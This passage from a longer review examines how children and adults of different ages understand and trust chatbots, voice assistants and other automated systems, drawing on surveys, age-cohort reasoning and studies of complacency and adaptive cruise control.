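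The first explanation became less common with each grade and did not appear after grade 6, while learning from data was the most common explanation by grade 7. This is the clearest evidence that children's knowledge of how AI works improves with age, but it comes from visitors to a science event, only eight of whom were in grade 8. Children could also have picked up a phrase such as "recognize patterns in data" at school without being able to apply it, like the US adults who knew that AI learns from text but thought it looks up its answers in a database.

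Some of the children's ideas were already out of date. In the puzzle-design session, one child hoped that AI wouldn't google the answers, and two others replied that it couldn't. Chatbots could search the web by then, although they wouldn't normally do so for this kind of puzzle.

According to Jayathilake and Ma, some children explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired, scared or dead, and others thought that it wasn't listening. Some then used simpler words, as they might with a younger child. Hong and others have argued that surprises such as breakdowns and fabrications push people towards a better understanding of AI, but these children fitted the surprise into the theory they already had instead of concluding that it was a machine. Others got frustrated and gave up on the chatbot, which would have ended their chances to learn more about it.

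### Teenagers

Researchers have studied teenagers, especially those close to 18, less than younger children. In Jayathilake and Ma's review, 21 of the 35 studies included 12-year-olds, the most common age, and few included 17-year-olds. The reviewers report that children treated chatbots as romantic partners, or deliberately abused or manipulated them to get a reaction, only from about age 12. Both findings come from a single study, and researchers are unlikely to ask six-year-olds about romance, so the review can't show that these behaviours begin in adolescence.

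Teenagers were rude to computer programs long before the current chatbots. Andries and Robertson cite a 2008 study of US students aged 14 and 15 who used a text-based teaching assistant. More than 40 percent of the interactions were inappropriate, ranging from impoliteness to sexually explicit language. A teenager who insults a chatbot may think it can be hurt, or may be sure it can't and so want to see what it will say.

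Confiding in a chatbot is also ambiguous evidence of what a child thinks it is. Some older children and teenagers told chatbots about family conflicts or suicidal thoughts because a chatbot, unlike a person, would not judge them. That reason depends on knowing that a chatbot isn't a person, though they could still be mistaken about who else can read the conversation. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children's media use, in which a third of teenage AI users found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends, but teenagers can feel this way without thinking that the AI enjoys the conversation too.

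The review also found that younger children described chatbots as made by humans but able to think for themselves, while teenagers did not. Jayathilake and Ma suggest that teenagers may have developed a more precise idea. But only two studies reported this description, so its absence among teenagers is weak evidence of a change with age. If the description does disappear with age, that would count against the proposal that children are forming a lasting new category.

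### Separating age from experience

Older children have often had more experience with technology, so these differences may not be due to age alone. In *The minds of machines*, older children had encountered more kinds of device. In Scotland, by contrast, older children used their smart speakers less often than younger children did. As with adults, differences between age groups may also be cohort effects.

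Several of the researchers recorded children's experience:

| Study | Measure of experience | Relation to children's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Flanagan and colleagues, ages 4–11 | Number of kinds of device encountered, 0 to 4 | No significant link |
| Festerling and colleagues, ages 7–11 | Presence and use of voice assistants, 0 to 7 | Explained about 3% of differences in psychological qualities attributed to technology |
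| Dangol and colleagues, grades 3–8 | Types of AI used | No significant link with explanation given |
| Andries and Robertson, ages 8–11 | Smart speaker at home | No comparison, since 92% had one |
| Kim and colleagues, ages 5–6 | Chatbot use | Not tested, since only two children had used one |

The survey by Festerling and colleagues best separates age from experience, because the two were nearly unrelated among its participants. Parents reported whether there were voice assistants at home, in the child's room and among friends and family, and whether the child used them regularly. Children with more exposure attributed slightly more psychological qualities to technology. One would expect them to attribute fewer if living with a device taught children that it has no feelings.

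The link is weak evidence, though. The researchers tested six links in this way, and if none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result. Few children had little exposure, since the typical score was 5 out of 7, and even the "lower exposure" group included children who scored 5. A family that puts a voice assistant in a child's bedroom may also talk about technology differently from a family without one.

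The lack of significant links elsewhere doesn't show that experience has no effect. Flanagan and colleagues counted kinds of device but not how often children used them, and only 13 percent of the children had no exposure. About 34 of Dangol and colleagues' participants had used chatbots, and the link between chatbot use and children's explanations was close to the usual threshold for significance. A larger sample might have shown whether the link was real.

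None of these studies compared children who had a device at home with otherwise similar children who didn't. That comparison is becoming harder to make as more families get the devices. Andries and Robertson cite surveys by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which the share of children with access to a smart speaker rose from six in ten in 2020–21 to more than eight in ten in 2022. Families without one may be unusual in other ways.

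Researchers have rarely followed the same children over time to see how their ideas change. Lovato (2019), in *Children Finding Answers Through Conversational Agents*, studied children's use of voice assistants at home for two weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off but too short for the children to mature much. Festerling and colleagues describe longer records showing that families often use a voice assistant less after the first weeks and then settle into stable habits. Like adults' chat logs, these records don't show what users believe.

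Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* has a more suitable design because it interviews a small group of children repeatedly over years about the media they use. Such interviews could show how a child's explanation of a chatbot changes and what the child thinks changed it, but not how common the change is or whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

### From scripted assistants to fluent chatbots

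The voice assistants in the older studies had a limited set of functions and often failed to understand children, which gave the children evidence of the machines' limits. A six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa couldn't get upset because "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that'". A chatbot would probably have continued the conversation with sympathy or a disclaimer, and the child might have drawn a different conclusion. If older children become more sceptical because they have met more of these failures, children who grow up with fluent chatbots may become sceptical later. Fluency should make less difference if the scepticism comes from a maturing idea of living things.

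Jayathilake and Ma think conversation alone is enough to make children see a chatbot as human. In ten of the studies they reviewed, children anthropomorphised characters that don't look human, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon. But these characters came with voices, animation or stories, and children treat animals in picture books as people without any conversation. To test the claim, researchers would have to give some children a scripted version of a character and others a fluent version with the same appearance.

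Comparing the existing studies can't replace such an experiment, because the children's experience with the systems differed. Flanagan and colleagues asked about Alexa after showing children a short video. Most of the Scottish children could draw on experience with a smart speaker at home, while the children asked about Fluffo had just spent up to 20 minutes telling stories with it. Dangol and colleagues cite research by Dietz and others in which children aged 3 to 8 did not consistently distinguish between the minds of humans and of conversational AI, which suggests that some young children attribute many human mental abilities to fluent systems. Yet most of the children who used plain ChatGPT in the Bay Area did not think afterwards that AI has feelings.

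Children can class something as a machine and still attribute a mind to it. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because researchers have seen it with robots, voice assistants and chatbots. It is less certain that children attribute fewer social and emotional qualities to chatbots as they get older, because studies of chatbots have been small and short, and have seldom put the same questions to children across a wide range of ages. What children learn about the limits of scripted assistants may also mislead them. A child who is used to Alexa giving no answer when it lacks the information could assume that a chatbot has the information whenever it answers confidently.

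### Whether children are deceived or pretending

Some critics argue that giving machines humanlike qualities is deceptive. Andries and Robertson cite a 2010 warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that it could lead children to overestimate what the machines can do. One reply is that children are playing. A child who gives a teddy bear tea doesn't think the bear can drink, and a child who asks a chatbot for its favourite colour may also be playing. Peters raised this possibility, among others, about adults who say that chatbots are conscious.

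In eight of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children understood that the chatbot was a machine but still treated it as a social partner. A child might, for instance, say that people had programmed it and still ask whether it felt happy. Jayathilake and Ma describe this as suspension of disbelief rather than confusion about reality. They also cite Festerling and Siraj, who argue that children's anthropomorphism is more than pretence, because dealing with such machines can change what children think it means to be human.

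A child who knows that people programmed a chatbot isn't necessarily pretending when they treat it as having feelings. One of the Scottish children thought that a smart speaker might have feelings "deep down" because of its programming. Pretending also requires a child to know what is real, and many of the children weren't sure. Some of them thought it better, as a precaution, to treat a smart speaker as if it had feelings in case there was "someone inside".

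One can often tell whether a child is pretending or believes what they say by what they do when something depends on it. For example, children who serve mud pies don't eat them. A researcher could stop the game and ask a child whether the chatbot will be lonely when someone turns it off, or let the child choose between playing outside and staying to keep it company. A child who says the chatbot is sad but happily goes outside is probably pretending, while one who stays behind or asks an adult to leave it on may believe it is sad. Neither the interviews nor the questionnaires included a test like this.

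The reply also covers only part of the worry. A child who thinks that Alexa always gives the right answer, or that nobody else can hear what they tell it, isn't playing a game. Andries and Robertson found that children lacked an accurate understanding of data privacy, and they cite research suggesting that children who trust a voice assistant may tell it too much about themselves. A child can overshare in this way even while knowing that the assistant has no feelings.

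## Comparisons between adult age groups and generations

When a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old explain chatbots differently, the cause could be their age or their generation. Researchers can't tell which from one survey, because the older person was also born 50 years earlier.

### Why a second survey doesn't settle it

Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers ask children in 2021 and again in 2026 whether a voice assistant is alive, and these invented percentages say yes:

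| Survey year | 6-year-olds | 11-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40% | 20% |
| 2026 | 50% | 30% |

Perhaps belief falls 4 points with each year of age, but rises 2 points at every age each calendar year because the assistants are getting more talkative. The 11-year-olds would then be 20 points below the 6-year-olds in both surveys, and both age groups would be 10 points higher in 2026 than in 2021. This explanation fits all four figures.

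But perhaps each year of age lowers the figure by only 2 points, and each later year of birth raises it by 2 points because more of the later-born children had a talking device around from infancy. The calendar year would then have no effect. In either survey, the 11-year-olds would be 20 points below the 6-year-olds, 10 because they are older and 10 because they were born earlier. The 6-year-olds of 2026 would be 10 points above those of 2021 because they were born five years later. This account also fits all four numbers, but it halves the effect of age.

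Following the same children wouldn't show whether the calendar account or the birth-year account is right. Those who were 6 in 2021 were 11 in 2026, and their share fell from 40 to 30 percent. This fits both the calendar account, in which age lowered the share by 20 points and the calendar raised it by 10, and the birth-year account, in which age lowered it by 10 points.

Let *a* be the effect of one more year of age, *p* the effect of one more calendar year, and *c* the effect of being born one year later. Within a single survey, someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the answers change by *a* − *c* per year of age. From one survey to the next, people of a given age were born later, so the answers change by *p* + *c* per calendar year. The invented figures fix *a* − *c* at −4 and *p* + *c* at 2, but they are consistent with any value of *c*. Setting *c* to 0 gives the calendar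 account, and setting it to 2 gives the birth-year account. If *c* is 4, then *a* is 0 and children don't grow out of the belief. As long as all three effects are linear, adding more surveys and age groups doesn't make *c* any less uncertain.

If we assume that neither later calendar years nor later birth years make children less likely to call the assistant alive, *c* must lie between 0 and 2, so growing up lowers the share who do by 2 to 4 points a year. Researchers can also measure the supposed cause directly. If exposure to devices in infancy matters, children whose families bought an assistant early should call it alive more often than other children of the same age in the same year, though such families may differ in other ways. If the share jumps at every age within a few months, a difference between generations is a poor explanation, because the population is nearly the same before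 and after.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Adults of different ages also differ in how much they have used chatbots, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of age. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of people aged 65 and over. The gap in awareness was similar, with 66 percent of the younger group and 20 percent of the older group having heard a lot about chatbots.

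The survey gives each kind of use as a share of all adults in an age group. Dividing by the share who use chatbots at all shows what the users do:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Of users: daily | 47% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Of users: to search for information | 82% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Of users: for medical advice | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
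| Of users: for fun or entertainment | 50% | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| Of users: for emotional support or advice | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Of users: extremely or very confident | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |

Rounding could move the figures for the oldest group by up to 4 points, and that group has the fewest users, so its small differences from the others mean little. One large difference is that older users are much less likely to want comfort or amusement, though they search for information as often as younger users do. People who use a chatbot mostly as a reference work, asking only for facts and medical advice, might be more inclined to think it looks things up. They also see less of the joking and sympathy that might make it seem like a person.

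Older people may get the idea that chatbots look up answers from reading AI summaries in search results, without using a chatbot. Among those aged 65 and over, 38 percent read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, while 23 percent use chatbots. So at least 15 percent of the age group read these summaries but don't use chatbots.

Older users are also newer to chatbots on average. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who reported using one rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2026, which suggests that about half of the 2026 users had started within the previous two years. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 55 to 66 percent, which suggests that about one in six had. These estimates are rough because the question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, and because some people moved from one age group to the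 next. Still, a survey that compares 70-year-old users with 25-year-old users is partly comparing newcomers with people who have used several versions.

A quarter of older people use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of younger people, so the older users in a comparison are less typical of their age group. Older people who took up chatbots early may be better educated or more interested in gadgets than others their age. Even if they understood chatbots as well as young users do, that wouldn't show that older people in general would if they used them.

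### Expecting harm is not a theory of how it works

Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, but they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48 percent of them thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of people aged 30 to 49, 38 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 35 percent of those 65 and over.

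Part of this difference arises because 21 percent of the oldest group weren't sure, compared with 8 percent of the youngest. Among people who expected the effect to be mainly good or mainly bad, 77 percent of adults under 30 expected it to be bad, only 7 to 9 points more than the 68 to 70 percent in each older group. The age groups hardly differed on whether AI is advancing too quickly, with 61 to 65 percent of each saying that it is.

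None of these answers measures understanding. Two people can both expect a language model to put illustrators out of work, even if one knows exactly how it chooses its next word and the other believes it copies pictures from a database. A gloomy answer also doesn't show that people distrust what a chatbot tells them. A YouGov poll from the same month found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, although those who trusted it a fair amount or a great deal were a minority in every age group. Younger adults were therefore both more trusting and more worried, which is consistent if they were thinking about chatbots' answers when asked about trust, and about jobs when asked about society.

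Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 73 percent of those under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. The share rose by 3 to 8 points in the older groups. Young adults looking for a first job have reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to what they think a chatbot is.

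### Young adults' growing concern

The same report also has something rare in this field, a question with the same wording for six years and separate results by age. These are the shares of US adults who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
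| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which is strong evidence of a period effect. The spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, is an obvious possible cause, though the figures can't confirm it.

After 2023, concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30, barely changed among those aged 65 and over, and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The four groups averaged fewer than 900 people each in 2026, so a change of 3 or 4 points could be chance, but the 13- and 12-point changes are larger than that. The invented example assumed that everyone's concern changes by the same amount each calendar year, which evidently didn't happen here.

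Many people in their twenties must have become more worried between 2021 and 2026, because new people entering the group are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 31 to 55 percent. Over that period, people born in about five of the group's twelve birth years turned 30 and left, and younger people replaced them. If the rate among the seven remaining birth years had stayed at 31 percent, about 88 percent of the newcomers would have to be worried to bring the average up to 55, since (7 × 31 + 5 × 88)/12 is about 55. That is hard to believe, since no age group in the table has ever gone above 61 percent.

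Changes in who belongs to the 50-to-64 group can't plausibly explain the fall in its share of people more concerned than excited, from 59 to about 47 percent between 2023 and 2026. Only about three of the group's fifteen birth years were replaced in that time, so turnover could account for the whole fall only if none of the newcomers were more concerned than excited. Unless the samples were very unrepresentative, people in their fifties and early sixties became less worried while people in their twenties became more worried.

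Other polls also found that young people had become less positive about AI. Gallup's repeated survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that the change was most pronounced among young adults. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) cites another Gallup poll, in which 18 percent of Gen Z felt hopeful about AI, down 9 percentage points from 2025.

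The share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 29 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2026. A trait that people carry from birth, or from growing up with smartphones, can't explain this rise, because most of the people in the group were the same in both years. Headlines about a generation turning against AI nevertheless make it sound like a cohort effect. Something happened in those years that affected people of that age more than others. It might affect the next group of people in their twenties just as much, which would suggest that the cause is being young, or it might change the views of the current group for life. Researchers will be able to distinguish these possibilities only once today's young adults are middle-aged.

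### Beliefs about AI minds

Representative surveys provide much less evidence about how adults of different ages see AI minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey and reports that opinions differed significantly by age, among many other characteristics. The survey covers moral concern, bans and forecasts as well as minds, so this general finding doesn't establish that younger adults see more of a mind in AI.

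In Kirk and colleagues' trial, belief in AI consciousness was 0.13 points lower for each extra year of age. In the algebra above, −0.13 estimates *a* − *c*. The difference could arise because people become more sceptical as they age or because people born earlier have always been more sceptical. All the participants had also agreed to spend time talking to a chatbot, which makes the older ones especially unusual.

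The AIMS survey shows another way age can affect a result. Between the 2021 and 2023 waves, average ratings of AI's capacity to experience emotions rose from 34.3 to 36.8 out of 100, and ratings of its capacity to think analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1. But the share of the sample aged 55 and over fell from 45 to 39 percent, in line with the census estimates the researchers used each time. If older people see less of a mind in AI, a younger sample would raise the average even if nobody had changed their view.

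The change in the age mix probably had a small effect. If people under 35 rated AI's emotions 10 points higher than people over 55, with the middle group halfway between, it would have raised the average by about half a point. It could account for the whole rise of 2.5 points only if the youngest and oldest groups were more than 40 points apart, a far larger difference than anything in Kirk and colleagues' data suggests. So most of the rise was probably real, though small.

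The meaning of a repeated question about AI minds can also change even when its wording stays the same. AIMS respondents are asked whether any robots or AIs "that currently exist" are sentient, and the systems that exist in 2026 differ from those that existed in 2021. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public put the chance that AI had subjective experience at 5 percent for 2024 and 30 percent for 2034. Someone who holds both of these views and keeps them will give a much higher answer in 2034. That would look like a period effect on beliefs, and in a sense it would be one, but the person's theory of what it takes to have a mind would not have changed.

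### Young people with AI companions

Young adults who use chatbots for company do not necessarily think of them as a kind of person. In November 2026 Gallup published a study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent for advice and 33 percent as a companion.

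That last figure is much higher than the one for the US, where only 7 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that they ever use chatbots for companionship. The two figures cover different countries and ages, and people may have had different ideas of what counts as companionship. Young people who say they have used AI as a companion may have tried it only briefly. By either figure, using chatbots for companionship is much less common than using them to look things up.

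The young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness. This fits the theory that people anthropomorphise partly because they want company, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The researchers also warn against comparing ratings of AI companions with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things from each.

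The study had no respondents over 22, so it can't show whether young people differ from older adults. It found large differences between countries within the same generation. Almost 40 percent of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with 20 percent in the US, Canada and the UK. Among those with AI companions, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12 percent of Poles did. All of these people were born within about eight years of one another and first encountered chatbots at roughly the same age. If growing up with chatbots gave a generation a shared idea of what they are, the answers would probably be more alike, although people in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

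### Do older people misunderstand more?

There is some evidence for the stereotype. In the Searchlight survey, older people tended to think that programmers had written rules for AI to follow, and far fewer Baby Boomers than members of Gen Z knew what "LLM" stands for. Not knowing the abbreviation is only a gap in vocabulary, but the belief about rules is a real mistake, though it described most software well for much of these people's lives. If they are still applying what they learned about computers in 1985, that is a cohort effect, and today's young adults won't necessarily make the same mistake at 70, though they may make a new one by applying what they learned about ChatGPT in 2023 to whatever people use in 2070.

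Older people seem, if anything, less likely than younger people to attribute minds to chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, they were somewhat less inclined to think AI conscious, and older chatbot users in the US seldom turn to chatbots for emotional support. If attributing feelings to chatbots is the main error, young people seem to make it more often. But philosophers dispute whether it is an error, so it is safer to conclude only that these results don't support the stereotype about older people.

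Older people are also more likely than younger people to say they aren't sure. Besides the 21 percent who couldn't say how AI would affect society, 29 percent of people 65 and over couldn't say how it would affect them personally, compared with 12 percent of adults under 30. In many surveys, researchers can't distinguish people who have no theory of chatbots from people who have a mistaken one.

Whether a survey offers "not sure" as an answer can change how age groups compare. Suppose that 30 percent of both young and old people know how a chatbot produces its answers. Among the young, 60 percent have a wrong theory and 10 percent have none. Among the old, 30 percent have a wrong theory and 40 percent have none. If the survey offers "not sure" and people use it honestly, 60 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old will give a wrong answer. If everyone has to choose, and people with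 no theory pick an option that sounds familiar, such as a database, 70 percent of each group will be wrong. The Searchlight question about how chatbots answer counted nobody as not knowing, so comparing age groups on it mixes ignorance with error, in proportions that probably differ by age.

People who know they don't understand how a chatbot works may ask a relative before acting on its advice, while those who are sure that it copies from reliable pages have no reason to ask. About a quarter of chatbot users aged 65 and over were highly confident in their ability to use one, compared with nearly half of users under 30. The older users' lower confidence may be more accurate, since the Rutgers survey found that daily users were much more confident than other people but knew hardly any more. Older users may also just be less skilled at using chatbots. Testing these explanations would require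 asking people of different ages to predict what a chatbot will do and say how sure they are, then checking whether they were right.

Such a test would have to compare people with similar experience. If 25-year-olds who began using chatbots in 2022 did better than 70-year-olds who began last year, the difference could be due to youth or practice. Giving both groups the same unfamiliar product, and testing them at the start and again after some weeks, would help separate the two. It would also show whether older people learn from their mistakes more slowly, as distinct from starting with more of them.

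### What repeated questions can show about generations

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by age and by AI use for core questions that the centre asked roughly 1,330 US adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. People hardly age over four months, and hardly any new adults join the population, so a shift between the two surveys is a period effect or chance. For the same reason, comparing the two surveys can't show how generations differ.

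A longer series is more useful, but it also matters whether the same people answer each time. AIMS excludes anyone who took part in an earlier wave, so researchers can only compare averages. The Pew Research Center surveys draw on a standing panel, so researchers could in principle see whether the same people changed their answers. Results by single birth year, or at least by narrow bands, would also help. A band as wide as 30 to 49 groups people born in 1977 with those born in 1996, and a quarter of its birth years leave it in five years.

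These series mostly repeat questions about feelings and expectations. AIMS also repeats questions about minds, but the Searchlight questions about how chatbots learn and answer come from a single survey. Repeating them in 2030, with the same wording and with birth years recorded, could show whether people born in the 1950s still thought that programmers write the rules, and whether people born in the 2000s had kept the ideas they had at 20.

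## Experiments and field studies on trust in automated systems

People's ideas about a chatbot matter most when they decide whether to act on its answer. Surveys and chat logs seldom show whether that decision was right, but experiments can, because the researchers know in advance which advice is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have run such experiments for decades on autopilots, factory controls and cars. They have also tracked people's mental models of older systems for up to six months, whereas the chatbot trials lasted about a month at most.

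### How to measure reliance

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A user who accepts everything will be right 90 percent of the time, which sounds sensible, but they have accepted all ten wrong answers, so their overreliance is total. Here is how that user compares with one who rejects ten answers at random and one who catches half of the errors but also rejects nine good answers:

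| Invented user | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy if their own replacements are always right | Final accuracy if their replacements are right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Rejects ten at random | 90% | 10% | 91% | 86% |
| Catches half the errors | 50% | 10% | 95% | 88% |

A user's final accuracy depends on both spotting the chatbot's bad answers and finding better ones. The user who catches half the errors is the best judge of the chatbot, but they end up less accurate than the user who accepts everything if their own answers are right only half the time.

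Overreliance and underreliance are more informative when added together. A user who accepts a random 70 percent of answers will accept about 70 percent of the wrong ones and reject about 30 percent of the right ones. Random acceptance gives a total of about 100 percent whatever share the user accepts, so only a lower total shows that someone can tell good answers from bad. In the table, only the user who catches half the errors has a lower total, at 60 percent.

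An acceptance rate alone, such as the share of permission requests that Claude Code users approve, doesn't show this.

### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on how people use automated equipment. It treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when they are vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Reliance is a behaviour that doesn't always follow from trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a student may distrust a chatbot but use it to meet a deadline.

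People tend to misuse a system when they trust it to do more than it can. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People who trust a useful system too little may reject it, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

Someone's trust can also match a chatbot's average accuracy but be wrong for each topic they ask about. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 percent of the time about cooking and 60 percent of the time about local buses, and someone asks about both equally often. If they expect every answer to have a 79 percent chance of being right, their trust matches the average, but it is too low for recipes and too high for buses. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what a system can do lead to only small differences in how much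 people trust it. Trust should also be specific to the function and the moment, which is hard with a chatbot that searches the web for one question but not for the next.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. A folk theory is a belief about process. People also infer one of these from another. For example, a user who has had many good answers may conclude that the chatbot copies them from reliable pages, and so become more confident that future answers will be good, without having any new evidence.

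A person's general tendency to trust is a poor guide to how well they check an automated system. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they call for more research.

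### Whether practice removes complacency

Complacency, in this research, means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

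Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to where people direct their attention, so a person can have an accurate mental model of a system and still miss its errors. For example, someone who knows that chatbots invent references may still paste one into a report unchecked when busy with other tasks. More experience with the chatbot would not necessarily help, since this person already knows about the problem.

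Automation bias can lead people to follow a decision aid's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it. Chatbot users could easily make the second mistake. If someone asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract and it lists five, they may not look for a sixth.

Unlike someone monitoring an autopilot, a person reading a chatbot's answer can take as long as they like, because the answer stays on the screen. But people often turn to a chatbot because they are short of time, which is when complacency occurs.

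### Six weeks with a display on the door

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed office workers' theories about a machine-learning system for six weeks. Screens outside four managers' offices used a scale from green to red to show whether it was a good time to interrupt. The software estimated this from sound, keyboard and mouse activity, the windows open on the manager's computer, and nearby wireless signals. It had learned the patterns over three months in which it prompted the managers every hour to report how interruptible they were. Eight people who worked for these managers and knew no programming each gave five interviews about how they thought the system worked, the first before the screens went up.

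Participants' beliefs about what the system sensed became more accurate, but only because they dropped wrong guesses. On average, they named about two correct sensors in both the first and last weeks. They didn't always drop guesses for good reasons. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but did so because they were "too Big Brother", not because of how the display behaved. Another had correctly guessed that the system sensed sound, but dropped the guess after carefully observing that the colour hadn't changed following a conversation in the manager's office.

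Their theories of how the system turned this information into a colour hardly changed. Three people thought that it compared current activity with past averages or statistics, which was close to the truth. Two imagined a simple list of rules, and two a ranked list of activities with extra rules for special cases. One person believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, this person suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing but hadn't pressed the key.

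Some workers, including this one, had screens that also listed up to three of the readings behind each estimate. The readings were evidence against manual control, but this worker thought they were there to justify the manager's choice. The extra information had no detectable effect on the other workers' theories either. When they learned about a new sensor from the screen, they usually forgot it by the following week.

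The workers saw evidence that could have corrected their beliefs. The system could not detect whether a manager was in the room, so it sometimes showed an absent manager as available. But workers who thought managers set the colour by hand could say that the manager had forgotten to change it, and those who thought the system followed rules could add another rule to their explanation. The stakes were also low, since workers could always listen at the door. In the 43 short surveys that people filled in at the screens, they reported only nine times that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt.

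Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is, but they behaved much like Kempton's thermostat owners and were similarly unsure. At the end, several told Tullio and colleagues that they had little confidence in their theories, though they had kept them for five weeks.

### Learning the limits of cruise control

Drivers have more reason to care how their equipment works. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car when a slower one is ahead, but its sensors can miss a motorcycle or an object in the road. Like a current chatbot, it works so often that people seldom see it fail.

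Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes two studies of people who were new to the system. Beggiato and Krems published one of them, a simulator experiment, in 2013. In it, 51 drivers each read one of three descriptions of the system. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one warned of problems that never occurred. They all then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks.

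The groups' mental models converged toward that of the accurately informed group. People who had been told too little learned about the real problems by encountering them, and people who had read false warnings tended to forget those warnings. This is good evidence that experience can correct a mistaken idea of what a system does. But every driver encountered the real problems in the simulator, and drivers on ordinary roads may not encounter them for years.

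*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports on 15 drivers who read the owner's manual for a car with adaptive cruise control, then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. The system limits they had read about but didn't encounter tended to disappear from their mental models.

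Forgetting a warning made people's beliefs more accurate in the simulator, where the warning was false, but less accurate on the road, where it was true. Drivers can't tell which case they are in, because they know only that they have read about a problem and never seen it. The same is true of someone who has read that a chatbot may invent court cases but has spent a year asking it only about recipes.

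### Six months of ownership

The longest of these studies followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), in *Longer-term exposure vs training*, recruited 39 new owners and tested them six times over about six months. The test had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenarios. Eight of these items concerned what the system does, and 15 concerned what it can't handle. Here are the average scores of the 37 owners who finished:

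| Measure | Week 1 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| What it can't handle | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in the answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Owners knew what the system does from the start, so they had little room to improve on that. They seem to have learned something about its limits, but their gains in knowledge were small enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.08 for the whole test). Their confidence, however, clearly grew by more than chance could explain. The confidence figures come from a four-point scale on which the lowest possible score is 25 percent, so subtracting knowledge from confidence doesn't show how overconfident the owners were.

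The averages combine owners who differed greatly. Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by their final scores and found 12 who were highly confident although they got only 67 percent of the questions right. Over the six months, this group's confidence rose by 18.5 points and its knowledge fell by 3.6. Another 18 finished with scores around 90 percent, and eight of them were not especially confident.

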